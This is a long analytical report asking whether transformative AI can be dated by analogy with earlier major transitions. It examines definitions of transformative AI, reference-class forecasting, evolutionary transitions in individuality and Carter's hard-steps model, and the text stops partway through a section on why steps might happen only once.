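# Whether transformative AI can be forecast as one event with common precursors

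## What is being forecast and what has to be checked

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Experts disagree about when, or whether, it will come. Most forecasters work from surveys of researchers, prediction markets or trends in computing power. Some treat its arrival as one more major transition, a change that reorganises life or society, as the origin of complex cells and the beginnings of farming and industry did. If those transitions followed a common pattern, forecasters might be able to use it to date the next one.

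That hope rests on several assumptions that are easy to run together. One of them is already sitting in the definition.

### The comparison inside the definition

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make risks from AI a priority, and he wanted a term for AI that matters because of its effect on the world, whether or not it resembles a human mind. He chose the two revolutions by asking which developments in history had been the most significant. Since both had happened within about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, he also thought it would be a mistake to dismiss a third such change as unprecedented.

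The definition of transformative AI uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as a measure of size, while the argument about precedent treats them as members of a series in which AI might come next. Using them as a measure doesn't establish that the series exists. A geologist can compare the energy of an explosion with that of an earthquake without concluding that they had the same cause. Still, it is easy to move from the comparison to the series. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), for instance, places AI third in a line of fundamental transformations, after the two revolutions.

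Karnofsky knew that his short definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a longer one, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do, unaided, all the work of the scientists who develop some other technology, and that technology goes on to drive a transition of this size.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of world wages, for roughly what people cost.
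- It drives such a transition itself, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Only the test about jobs and wages avoids comparing AI to the two revolutions, so a forecaster who distrusts historical comparisons should probably prefer it. However, AI could pass this test as soon as a capable system exists, before any employer has used it. Karnofsky accepts that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

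How big a change counts as "comparable" is also unclear. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to clarify what people mean by "transformative". They start from practical irreversibility, meaning that no motivated group could undo the change with the will, knowledge and resources it has. For example, an attempt to get rid of electricity today would very likely kill a great many people. Changes also differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and extremity (how large they are). This gives three levels.

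| Level | Kind of change | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Equally broad, and extreme enough to shift measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

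The names are easy to confuse, because what Karnofsky calls transformative is the top level here, and the middle level is much easier to reach. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity and someone who expects another industrial revolution can both predict "transformative AI by 2040" and mean different things. From here on, this report uses the term in Karnofsky's sense.

The analogues for the top level are also whole periods, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, rather than technologies like nuclear weapons and electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has ever caused change on that scale, and they think clusters of technologies did, possibly together with other social factors. But they also write that one critical technology seems to have driven each revolution at the start, domesticated plants for the agricultural and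 steam power for the industrial. Both claims can be true, since one technology may begin a change that a cluster completes, but a forecaster would look for different things depending on which claim they relied on.

### Abilities and effects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society rather than by what it can do, although people often use the two terms interchangeably.

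In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI almost purely by ability, as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten components, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, give each a tenth of the score, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. They state that the score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by ability, but in economic terms, as the ability to do "most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats such company definitions as political instruments, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all human-based definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general. A forecaster need not settle these disagreements but does have to say whose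 definition the forecast uses.

Transformative AI and AGI could each arrive without the other. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, argues that AI could transform society without reaching AGI. Karnofsky gave the example of systems that speed up science by reading papers, forming hypotheses and designing experiments but remain poor at much else. A company might also build AGI and keep it in-house for legal or strategic reasons, with little effect on anyone outside for some time.

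Forecast dates depend heavily on which event is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap within one survey is larger than most disagreements about AI timelines.

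### Three claims that come apart

Someone who hopes to date transformative AI from past transitions is making three claims, usually without separating them.

- Shared mechanism: one causal process produced the past transitions, so they are alike in how they happened as well as in how they look afterwards.
- Common precursors: something observable came before each of them, early enough to be of use.
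- One event: transformative AI will arrive as a single turning point, which a forecaster can put a date on.

Events can share a well-understood mechanism without sharing precursors that would make them predictable. Earthquakes are the clearest case. An earthquake happens when two blocks of the earth's crust, long held in place by friction, slide past one another. Yet according to the United States Geological Survey (USGS), nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake, and most earthquakes have no precursory events. People have pointed to swarms of small tremors, radon in local water and strange behaviour in animals, but these usually occur without an earthquake following. Forecasters in China did once issue a warning based on small earthquakes and unusual animal activity, and many people slept outdoors and survived. The next large earthquake in China had no precursors, and thousands died.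 USGS instead estimates the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area over a given number of years.

Events can also have common precursors without a shared mechanism. One restaurant closes because the cook left, another because the rent doubled, and a third because roadworks cut off the street, but each owner may start paying suppliers late some months before closing. A supplier who notices the late payments gets a warning without knowing the cause.

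The claim about one event can fail while the others hold. Children mature by much the same biological process, with signs that any parent can recognise, but there is no day on which a child becomes an adult, even though the law has to pick a birthday. The reverse is also possible. The first moon landing happened at a known time, and we can accept that without thinking it shared a mechanism with the beginnings of farming.

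Each claim, if true, would help a forecaster in a different way. A shared mechanism would justify using a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome among comparable past cases. Common precursors would give warning, and might do so even if the base rate were useless. A single date makes sense as a forecast if transformative AI is one event, but otherwise a forecast of "2035" leaves unclear what is supposed to happen that year. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

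### What counts as a precursor

The word "precursor" covers at least three things, and much of the optimism about early warning comes from mixing them up.

An enabling condition is something that must be in place before a transition can happen. For example, the size of an earthquake depends on the length of the fault, and no known fault is long enough for a magnitude 10, so USGS rules such earthquakes out. But a forecaster can infer very little about timing from the presence of a long fault, since it may not rupture for centuries. Likewise, a historian who shows that farming required plants fit for domestication has not shown that anyone could have predicted farming.

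A statistical warning sign is a change in a system's fluctuations before it reaches a tipping point. For example, a spinning top wobbles more and more widely before it falls, which an onlooker can see without knowing any physics. But stable systems also fluctuate. According to the USGS, temporary increases and decreases in the number of earthquakes are part of normal variation and do not indicate that a large one is imminent.

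A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that tends to change before the outcome does. For rapid gains in AI capability, Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant one to be how much AI systems are speeding up AI research. That speedup could drive an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI does the research. They suggest that anyone with long timelines should revise them if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. A leading indicator depends on a theory of what drives the outcome, and it can mislead if that theory is wrong.

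Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open the possibility that smaller transformations could warn of larger ones. But nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading, at least directly, to anything broader, and a sudden enough advance in AI could have radical effects without smaller ones first.

### Choosing the past cases

To get a base rate, a forecaster first picks a reference class, the set of past cases that the new one supposedly belongs to. In the 2021 post *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google. There are perhaps millions of start-ups, and nearly all end up nothing like Google, so her claim starts with a very low probability and needs good evidence to raise it.

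The right reference class is fairly obvious for start-ups but far from obvious for transformative AI. Karnofsky considers the objection that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human, so if the future is about as long as the past, the chance for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He then considers an analysis based instead on how long people have been trying to build AGI, which it counts by default from 1956. Its best estimate, as of 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The two sets of figures answer somewhat different questions, so they don't strictly conflict, but they are orders of magnitude apart even though both are meant as starting points for someone who has not yet looked at the details of AI.

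Another problem is that the class of great economic transitions is tiny. Two revolutions have only one interval between them, so we can't tell whether the spacing is regular, and adding a single case raises the count by half. The boundaries between cases are also partly a matter of taste. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report that the economist Robert Ayres counted five technological transformations since 1770 and treated the first two as together making up the first industrial revolution. Using his scheme changes the count from two transitions in 10,000 years to five in about two centuries, partly because it splits the first industrial revolution into two events.

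A large class can tolerate some variation in causes. Insurers can estimate a useful rate for house fires, even though fires have many causes, because there are many fires and the mix of causes changes slowly. With only two or five cases, the differences don't average out. The forecaster then needs an independent reason to think the cases belong together, and the best available reason is a shared mechanism.

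### Rival readings of history

The choice of past cases may influence the wider argument about AI more than the participants realise. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) examined the dispute over whether AGI would transform society. "Transformationalists" hold that it will (the strong version) or probably will (the weak one). Weak "skeptics" doubt particular models of technological growth, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. Fisher and Severini conclude that the sides differ mainly over philosophy and history, and much less over the technology. The two sides dispute whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how long a stretch of history is suitable for making predictions, and whether innovation will outrun, keep pace with or fall behind the bottlenecks that hold it back.

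Fisher and Severini's best illustration is the long dispute between Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's best-known book. Kurzweil sees an exponential curve in the record, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. Modis's approach has also produced a wrong forecast. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92% and still rising.

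Fisher and Severini based their study on prominent writers, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement among researchers at large has this source. Sarma and colleagues do offer some support for their explanation, noting that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Fisher and Severini's claim that transformationalists must defend continued exponential progress is less convincing. That requirement is fair to Kurzweil, but it seems too demanding for someone who only expects AI to pass Karnofsky's test about jobs and wages, which it might also do through steady progress.

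But a forecaster who argues from past transitions can't shrug the criticism off, since a reading of history is the main evidence for the forecast. The reading therefore needs checking, and because the three claims are independent, a failure at one check does not settle the rest. A sensible order is:

1. Did past transitions, in the evolution of life and then in human society, share a mechanism?
2. Did they give warning that anyone could have used at the time?
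3. Does the comparison hold for AI, which people build on purpose?
4. Will there be one turning point to date, or several?

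## Checking for a shared mechanism in the evolution of life

The history of life is a good place to start looking for a shared mechanism because biologists have a list of its major transitions and have debated for thirty years what they have in common. The list comes from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Earlier writers had described life as a hierarchy, with cells inside organisms and organisms inside societies, but *What are the major transitions?* (Herron, 2021) credits the book with the first comprehensive attempt to explain these levels within one framework.

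### The list and its two criteria

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry gave two criteria for a major transition. The first is a change in how living things store and pass on information. The second is that units that could reproduce independently before the transition can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole after it. The table gives their eight transitions, as *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists them, and shows which criteria each meets.

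| Before | After | New way of storing or passing on information? | Independent units become parts of a larger one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments | Doubtful | Yes |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Yes: linked genes travel together | Yes |
| RNA | DNA and protein | Yes: DNA takes over as the store | No |
| Prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | Partly: one cell inherits two genomes | Yes |
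| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | Yes: offspring mix two parents' genes | Disputed |
| Protists (single-celled eukaryotes) | Multicellular life | Yes: cells pass on their type when they divide | Yes |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies | Yes: signals and social learning | Yes |
| Primate societies | Human societies | Yes: language | No |

The information column takes more judgement than the other one. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a review with the same title as the book, the philosopher Okasha (2022) finds the idea of a "way" of transmitting genetic information unclear. Sex is the disputed case under the second criterion. Okasha leaves it out, but Richard Michod, a biologist who studies the origin of new units of selection, has included it in his later work.

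Szathmáry revised the list in 2015. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* (Koonin, 2016) gives the seven entries in his new version: protocells, prokaryotic cells, eukaryotic cells, photosynthetic eukaryotes, multicellular life, social animals with sterile castes, and societies with language. Szathmáry removed sex because he came to see it as part of how the eukaryotic cell developed and held together. He added photosynthetic eukaryotes, which arose when a eukaryotic cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium, much as an earlier cell had taken in the ancestor of mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy.

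The average interval between transitions therefore differs from version to version. Counting is hard even within one entry. Multicellular life is a single entry, but it evolved at least sixteen times according to an estimate Okasha cites, and at least three times according to Koonin.

### How separate units become one individual

The best candidate for a common mechanism applies to changes that meet the second criterion. Biologists call these transitions in individuality, because the larger whole becomes an individual on which natural selection can act. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* (2025) describes one process as common to all of them, in which a group of cooperating individuals evolves into a new kind of individual. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) divides this process into three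 overlapping stages.

1. **Formation.** Separate units start living together. Cells stay attached after dividing, or young wasps stay on the nest where they hatched.
2. **Maintenance.** Something keeps the group from falling apart when its members' interests differ. In many ants, bees and wasps, for example, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and they prevent one another from doing so. Biologists call this worker policing.
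3. **Transformation.** Members specialise until they can no longer live or reproduce alone, and the group becomes an individual.

West and colleagues (2015) instead used two stages, the formation of a cooperative group and its transformation. *Molecular patterns and processes in evolving sociality* (Sumner, Favreau and colleagues, 2023) applies these stages to wasps. In species at the first stage, queens and workers differ only in behaviour, and any worker could still reproduce. At the second stage, a wasp's caste is fixed while it develops, and the colony has passed a point of no return.

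### Why relatives join more easily

It isn't obvious why a unit would give up reproducing for the sake of a group. The usual answer is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Natural selection favours a costly act of help when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related.

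Suppose helping means having 10 fewer offspring. In a clone of cells r is 1, so selection favors helping if the recipient gains at least 11. Between full siblings r is 0.5, so the recipient has to gain at least 21. Between unrelated partners r is 0, so r times the benefit is always zero, and selection never favors a real sacrifice.

Insect workers are a more complicated case because a worker usually raises her mother's young rather than her sister's. Bourke therefore compares the worker's relatedness to the siblings she raises with her relatedness to the offspring she forgoes. If her mother mated with one male for life, both values are 0.5 and cancel out, so selection favors helping whenever b is greater than c, as in a clone. If the mother mated with many males, most of the young are half-siblings, related to the worker by about 0.25, and she would have to raise more than 20 of them to make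 up for 10 offspring of her own.

A clone still has an advantage over a monogamous family, because family members' interests can conflict over other things. If the founding queen dies, each daughter is more closely related to her own potential young than to a sister's, so their interests conflict over who replaces the queen. Members of a clone all have a relatedness of 1 to each other, so they have nothing to compete over, at least until mutations build up in a large body and some cause cancer. Bourke concludes that insect colonies began with conflict among their members, unlike multicellular life.

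### Two kinds of union

The biologist David Queller, reviewing the 1995 book, pointed out that it contained two kinds of union, which he called fraternal and egalitarian. A fraternal union joins similar, usually related units, such as the cells of an animal or the ants of a colony. In both of these examples, some members can give up reproduction entirely. An egalitarian union joins unlike or unrelated units. The standard case is the eukaryotic cell, which formed from a bacterium and an archaeon (a member of the other main group of prokaryotes). Both partners in that union benefit and keep reproducing.

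Hamilton's rule largely explains fraternal unions but explains almost nothing about egalitarian ones. The archaeon and the bacterium were not kin, so sacrifice was not worthwhile and each had to gain directly from the partnership. Egalitarian unions also stay together by different means. In most eukaryotes, only one parent passes on the mitochondria, which limits conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes.

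Jacobus Boomsma, another biologist, has proposed a deeper similarity. In Bourke's summary, each transition starts with two parties joined for life: the genomes of host and guest in the eukaryotic cell, egg and sperm in a multicellular body, the queen and her single mate in a colony. No new genes can enter the group afterwards. Bourke calls this a powerful unification, although he thinks it leaves out the family conflicts just described and does not fully specify how the closed group evolves.

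Boomsma also denies that loose insect societies are an intermediate stage on the way to colonies with fixed castes. In his account, those colonies descend from small closed families, never from open societies whose members could mate with outsiders. If he is right, a biologist who saw an open society grow more cooperative would have been wrong to expect a transition.

### How much a shared mechanism would explain

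Okasha grants that some principles probably apply to every transition in individuality. The smaller units must gain something in the short term by joining, some of them may exploit the rest, something must align their interests, and selection between groups must come to outweigh selection within them. But he doubts that such general principles explain what biologists most want to know. For the first protocell (a primitive compartment of replicating molecules), they want to know what the compartments were made of, how they formed, and the order of the steps. Those answers may have no counterpart in the origin of an ant colony.

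Researchers also risk finding the mechanism because they expect it. Okasha cites Rainey and colleagues (2014), who complained that microbiologists had come to call anything a microbe secretes a "public good", whether or not producing it lowered the microbe's fitness or helped its neighbours. The microbiologists seem to have assumed that every transition must involve a problem of cooperation.

Transitions in individuality probably share a mechanism, but only in a coarse sense, and Okasha considers it still open whether a theory could be both general enough to cover them all and specific enough to be useful. Knowing how cells combine also does not tell us when they will, which is a worse problem for a forecaster. Sumner and colleagues stress that species at the first stage are stable and not bound to reach the second. Most prokaryotic lineages have never gone through a transition, and prokaryotes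 remain the most abundant form of life. The rarity of some steps raises a separate question about chance.

Biologists do not agree on how abrupt the change is. Sumner and colleagues contrast a gradual route of many small genetic changes with a stepwise route, in which a large change in molecular machinery coincides with the point of no return. They think researchers have mostly assumed the gradual route without testing it. Studying the honeybees and ants that geneticists know best may not show which route evolution took, because these insects have already passed the point of no return and their genes may mainly reflect what happened afterwards.

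### The objection that the list has no unity

The argument so far has concerned only some of the eight entries, and critics doubt that the full list describes one kind of thing. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry admitted that the list was somewhat arbitrary. Queller thought their book was really two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation.

McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, start from the old idea of a Great Chain of Being, which ranks organisms from lower to higher with people near the top. They argue that a modern version would have to identify some quantity, such as intelligence or energy use, that increases from fish to reptiles to mammals to humans. They conclude that the 1995 list lacks any such theoretical unity. O'Malley and Powell (2016) make a similar criticism of both the original list and the 2015 version. By Herron's account,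 they object that the lists include events that fail any common set of criteria and omit others that meet them.

A forecaster who looks for a pattern in the steps that led to people faces a serious problem. A list of those steps will seem to progress towards people, whatever caused them. If someone picked the entries because they seemed important, a pattern in them may reflect how they were picked more than how evolution works.

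Szathmáry replied that having two criteria was "a feature not a bug". He argued that the link between them is a fact about the world. A body with many cell types needs a way for a liver cell to produce more liver cells, so the new individual cannot fully develop without a new form of inheritance. Colonies likewise need signals to act as a unit.

This argument is reasonable for bodies and colonies but much weaker for the genetic code, which changed how life stores information without combining independent organisms into a larger one. Two properties that are linked in several cases may not define a single class, especially when some entries on the list have only one of them.

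Herron and Okasha accept the criticism and narrow the class in response. Herron compares the problem with the reclassification of Pluto. Astronomers had discovered so many similar bodies that they could not keep Pluto as a planet without either admitting all of them or tailoring the definition to exclude them, so they chose a criterion and applied it. Herron would likewise count all and only the changes that produce a new population of evolutionary individuals. This excludes the genetic code and language and adds neglected events that meet the criterion. He hopes this will give biologists a larger sample from which to draw general principles.

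Okasha reaches nearly the same class. He argues that it avoids the unclear talk about information, suits the search for a general theory, and has the best chance of being a natural kind, a set of things that really are alike rather than grouped for convenience. He allows that fraternal and egalitarian transitions may be two sub-kinds within it. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* names four uncontroversial members: the first protocell, the eukaryotic cell, multicellular life, and insect-style societies with sterile workers.

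The narrow class still has no sharp boundary. Herron points out that individuality comes in degrees, so any line between incomplete and complete transitions is arbitrary, and an arrangement that looks half-finished may be stable.

### What the narrower class leaves out

The narrowing excludes language and the change from primate to human societies, which are the cases a forecaster of AI would most like to keep. The change to human societies is excluded because people in a society can still reproduce without becoming parts of a larger reproducing individual. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* also uses this change as its example of an entry that fails the second criterion.

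These cases are the nearest to AI. They involve communication, learning and knowledge that builds up across generations, while the remaining cases involve cells and insects that lose the ability to reproduce alone. The agricultural and industrial revolutions, which Karnofsky uses as the benchmark for transformative AI, also took place inside human societies. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* finds at least some features of such a transition in human cooperation, but having some of the features isn't enough to count as one.

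The members of the narrow class share a mechanism, at least in outline, but they don't include the cases that resemble AI. Those cases are only in the broad class, and nobody has shown that one process produced all its members. A forecaster who wants to use the evolutionary record therefore has to choose between the two classes, and it would be a mistake to argue for a shared mechanism from the narrow class and then apply the resulting base rate to the broad one.

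### Parasites as a common driver

Some biologists have looked for a common cause that does not depend on kinship. Koonin's 2016 paper proposes parasites as the cause. Wherever molecules copy themselves using a shared resource, parasites appear that use the resource without helping to make it. In experiments begun by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, researchers mixed the RNA of a virus with the enzyme that copies it and moved samples from one test tube to the next. After many transfers, the RNA had lost all its protein-coding genes and kept only the signals that the enzyme recognises.

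Mathematical models suggest that parasitic replicators will ruin a well-mixed population, but that a population divided into compartments can survive because the parasites cannot easily spread between them. Koonin argues that the same pressure from parasites helped to drive later transitions, at least as far as multicellular life. Experiments support the first step of this causal proposal, but the case is weaker for the most recent transitions. Koonin's table of what viruses and similar genetic elements contributed has tentative suggestions and question marks beside social animals, and only a question mark beside human language.

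### Transitions as a change of phase

Physics offers a more ambitious way to unify evolutionary transitions. Water boils at a temperature that depends on measurable conditions. If evolutionary transitions were phase transitions in the same sense, one might hope to know the conditions under which they occur.

New types of organism, such as the main groups of bacteria or of eukaryotes, seem to appear abruptly, without surviving intermediates, and biologists struggle to work out which group branched off first. *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* (Koonin, 2007) proposes that this is because evolution alternates between two phases. In the first, genes or whole cells mix and recombine so freely that separate lineages cannot form. The second begins when, occasionally, a stable combination emerges by chance. The mixing then dies down, and the combination's descendants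 branch into a tree. The usual explanation is instead that the groups split quickly and that time has since erased much of the evidence.

Koonin compares this to eternal inflation, a theory in cosmology in which space expands extremely fast and universes form like bubbles wherever the expansion stops. He presents the comparison as an analogy and doesn't derive the biology from the physics. In the reviews printed with the paper, William Martin objected that the argument had to be judged on biology and that cosmology was no help. Another reviewer, Leonid Mirny, asked what starts and ends the fast phase. Koonin answered that environmental events and spontaneous change both mattered, but this doesn't identify a condition that anyone could watch for.

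The model also does not easily fit every case. The third reviewer, Sergei Maslov, noted that the sudden appearance of most animal body plans in the Cambrian period is hard to explain by large-scale gene swapping, since multicellular animals already existed. Koonin agreed to leave the cause open. Maslov then suggested that if gene swapping was not essential, the analogy might extend to the internet, where a burst of innovation followed one invention. But without gene swapping, little of the mechanism is left beyond a fast, messy period followed by a slow, orderly one. The analogy extends easily because many things fit that pattern.

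Koonin says that the new lineages emerge at random and compares their unpredictability to that of events in a new universe. He concedes that the model is hard to test as a whole, but says that a definitive reconstruction of the deepest branches in the trees of bacteria, archaea or eukaryotes would count heavily against it. The model is therefore partly testable, but the test concerns how past transitions happened, and passing it would not help anyone predict the next one.

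Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, a group that includes Koonin, go beyond analogy and write down equations. They treat evolution as a form of learning in which organisms get better at predicting their surroundings. "Evolutionary temperature" measures how much randomness there is in the process, for instance from small populations or high mutation rates. "Evolutionary potential" measures how much it costs to make one more variable, such as a gene, available for adaptation. A third quantity, the grand potential, summarises the state of the whole system, and it takes one form for a collection of molecules and another for a collection of organisms. The origin of life is the point where the two are equal:

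Ω_molecules(T, M) = Ω_organisms(θ, μ)

Here T is ordinary temperature, M is chemical potential (the energy needed to add a molecule), θ is evolutionary temperature and μ is evolutionary potential. The units do better apart at high temperatures but do better by sharing below a critical temperature, so a transition requires a system robust enough to resist random disturbance.

How much of this is a derivation? For molecules the grand potential is proportional to T^α × exp(γM/T), and for organisms to μ^c × exp(bθ/μ), where the remaining letters are constants. Vanchurin and colleagues then consider two relations between the physical and the biological quantities:

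θ = (α/b) μ log T and M = (c/γ) T log μ

Substituting these into the first expression gives the second. The algebra is right, but the relations are illustrations chosen to make the two sides match, and the formula for organisms comes from a model that the paper offers only to show how the method works. The calculation therefore shows that such a transition is mathematically possible under those assumptions, not that life began this way. For eukaryotes, multicellular life and societies, the paper gives no calculation and states only that they should in principle follow the same scheme.

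One testable consequence of the theory is that more genes should be open to adaptation in large populations and in varied environments. This roughly fits the finding that soil bacteria tend to have more genes than bacteria in seawater. But this prediction concerns ordinary adaptation and could be true even if the theory's account of major transitions were wrong.

To predict a transition, someone would have to measure a population's evolutionary temperature beforehand and know the critical value. Vanchurin and colleagues describe a way to estimate ratios between temperatures by comparing how fitness is distributed in different equilibrium states, assuming that one mutation does not change the effect of another. Reconstructing the full grand potential would require observing a population long enough to see it pass through several such states. They call the theory "highly abstract", say it still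 needs validation, and report no data for any transition.

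## Checking whether evolutionary steps came by chance or by conditions

Life on Earth is perhaps 3.7 billion years old, but the oldest eukaryotic fossils are only about 1.65 billion years old. Knowing how simple cells merged to form eukaryotes does not explain the delay. Such a delay could mean that the step was extremely unlikely and eventually happened by chance, or that it was likely enough, but only after the planet had slowly changed. The difference matters for forecasting because a chance event comes without warning, whereas someone with the right instruments could have measured a slow change in conditions.

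### A coincidence between evolution and the Sun

The case for luck comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) compared three lengths of time:

- The time taken: evolution needed about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth.
- The time available: the Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years.
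- The time needed on average: how long evolution would typically take to produce such a civilisation if nothing cut it short. Nobody knows this figure.

The time evolution took and the time available differ by a factor of only about two, which Carter thought needed an explanation. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to be close.

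Carter then asked how long evolution takes on average to produce a civilisation. If it takes far less time than the Sun lasts, a civilisation should have appeared when the Sun was young, and Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. If it takes about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be another coincidence between unrelated processes, which he considered implausible. The remaining possibility is that it takes far longer than the Sun lasts. Most planets like Earth would then become uninhabitable before a civilisation arose. The rare civilisations that did arise would all find that they had done so in time, and most would find that a good part of the available time had passed, since arising earlier would take more luck.

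Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are probably very rare. His argument depends heavily on the premise that there is no good reason for a delay, and critics have focused on that premise.

### Why hard steps should look evenly spaced

Carter supposed that the route to intelligence included some number n of hard steps, meaning steps whose expected waiting time is long compared with the time available. Each step has a small, constant chance λ of happening per unit of time. Over a period t that is much shorter than the expected wait, the chance that it happens is roughly λt. The chance that all n steps have happened by time t is therefore proportional to

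t × t × … × t = tⁿ

If the steps must come in a fixed order, the chance is smaller by a constant factor but still grows as tⁿ. Doubling the time doubles the chance of completing one hard step but multiplies the chance of completing five by 32. Among planets that complete all n steps within the available time T, the share that have finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, so with many hard steps nearly all of them finish late.

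In 1983 this seemed to limit the number of hard steps tightly, because the Sun is only about halfway through its life. With two hard steps, a quarter of successful planets would have completed them by the halfway point, but with five only about 3% would have. Carter settled on one or two, perhaps the genetic code and the last stage in the development of the human brain. This surprised him because he had expected many.

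Carter later raised his estimate of n. Climate studies had suggested that the ageing Sun would make Earth too hot for life in about 1 billion years, rather than 5 billion, so most of the available time has already passed. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) put n between four and eight, with six as perhaps the best fit. Watson (2008) extended the same model and gave a best guess of about four.

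The model also gives an expected date for each step. If a step is very unlikely, it is about equally unlikely at every moment, so no part of the period is favoured. On a planet that completed all the steps in order, the dates therefore behave like n points that someone drops at random on a line of length T and then numbers from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, which all have the same average length. The expected date of step number r is

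rT/(n + 1)

and the average gap is T/(n + 1). The stretch left over after the final step should be about as long as a gap, too.

These formulas no longer contain the chances λ. If one hard step is a thousand times less likely than another, planets that complete it are a thousand times rarer, but on those planets both steps take equally long on average. *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), points out that a planet with observers must have completed its early steps in time for the later ones, however hard the early steps were. Life could therefore be hard to start even though it seems to have appeared early on Earth, which many people take as a sign that it starts easily.

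*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes Hanson's comparison with picking locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear about the attempt only if they succeed. One lock would normally take 10 hours and another 100, but in successful attempts each takes around 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average, because anyone who spent much longer ran out of time. A lock that normally took a million years would also take about that long in a successful attempt.

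### How well the record fits

Suppose there were five hard steps and 5.5 billion habitable years. The expected gap is 5.5/6, or about 0.92 billion years.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Daniel Mills and colleagues (2025) compared the candidate steps in eight earlier publications. The most common were the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the eukaryotic cell, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Using the least disputed evidence for each, they found an average gap of 0.84 billion years between steps. The shortest gaps were 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest 1.1 to 1.4 billion, depending on the date used for the eukaryotic cell.

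This is very close to the model's figure, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Under the model, a single gap has a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 billion years, so an observed average of 0.6 or 1.2 billion would also have been unsurprising. For this reason, Carter himself warned against taking the best fit too seriously.

Researchers also have much freedom in choosing the steps. The eight publications proposed anywhere from two to ten. Carter supported his choice of six using geologists' division of Earth's history into four eons. Under the model, the intervals between steps should be roughly equal, but two of the eons were about twice as long as the others, so he assigned two steps to each long eon and one to each short one. That may be right, but a researcher who can assign steps this way can make quite uneven intervals fit the model.

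Some researchers have used the biologists' list of major transitions as a list of hard steps. Mills and colleagues call this a category error, because a hard step must be both improbable and necessary for humans to evolve, and a major transition need not be either. Only three of the five popular candidates for hard steps are transitions in individuality (photosynthesis and the origin of humans are not), so even a perfect fit would not show that the steps shared a mechanism.

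### Other reasons why a step might happen only once

The main evidence that the steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. All living eukaryotes, for example, descend from a single ancestor. Eyes, by contrast, evolved perhaps 40 times, so biologists don't consider their evolution very improbable. Mills and colleagues argue that a step could look unique for other reasons.

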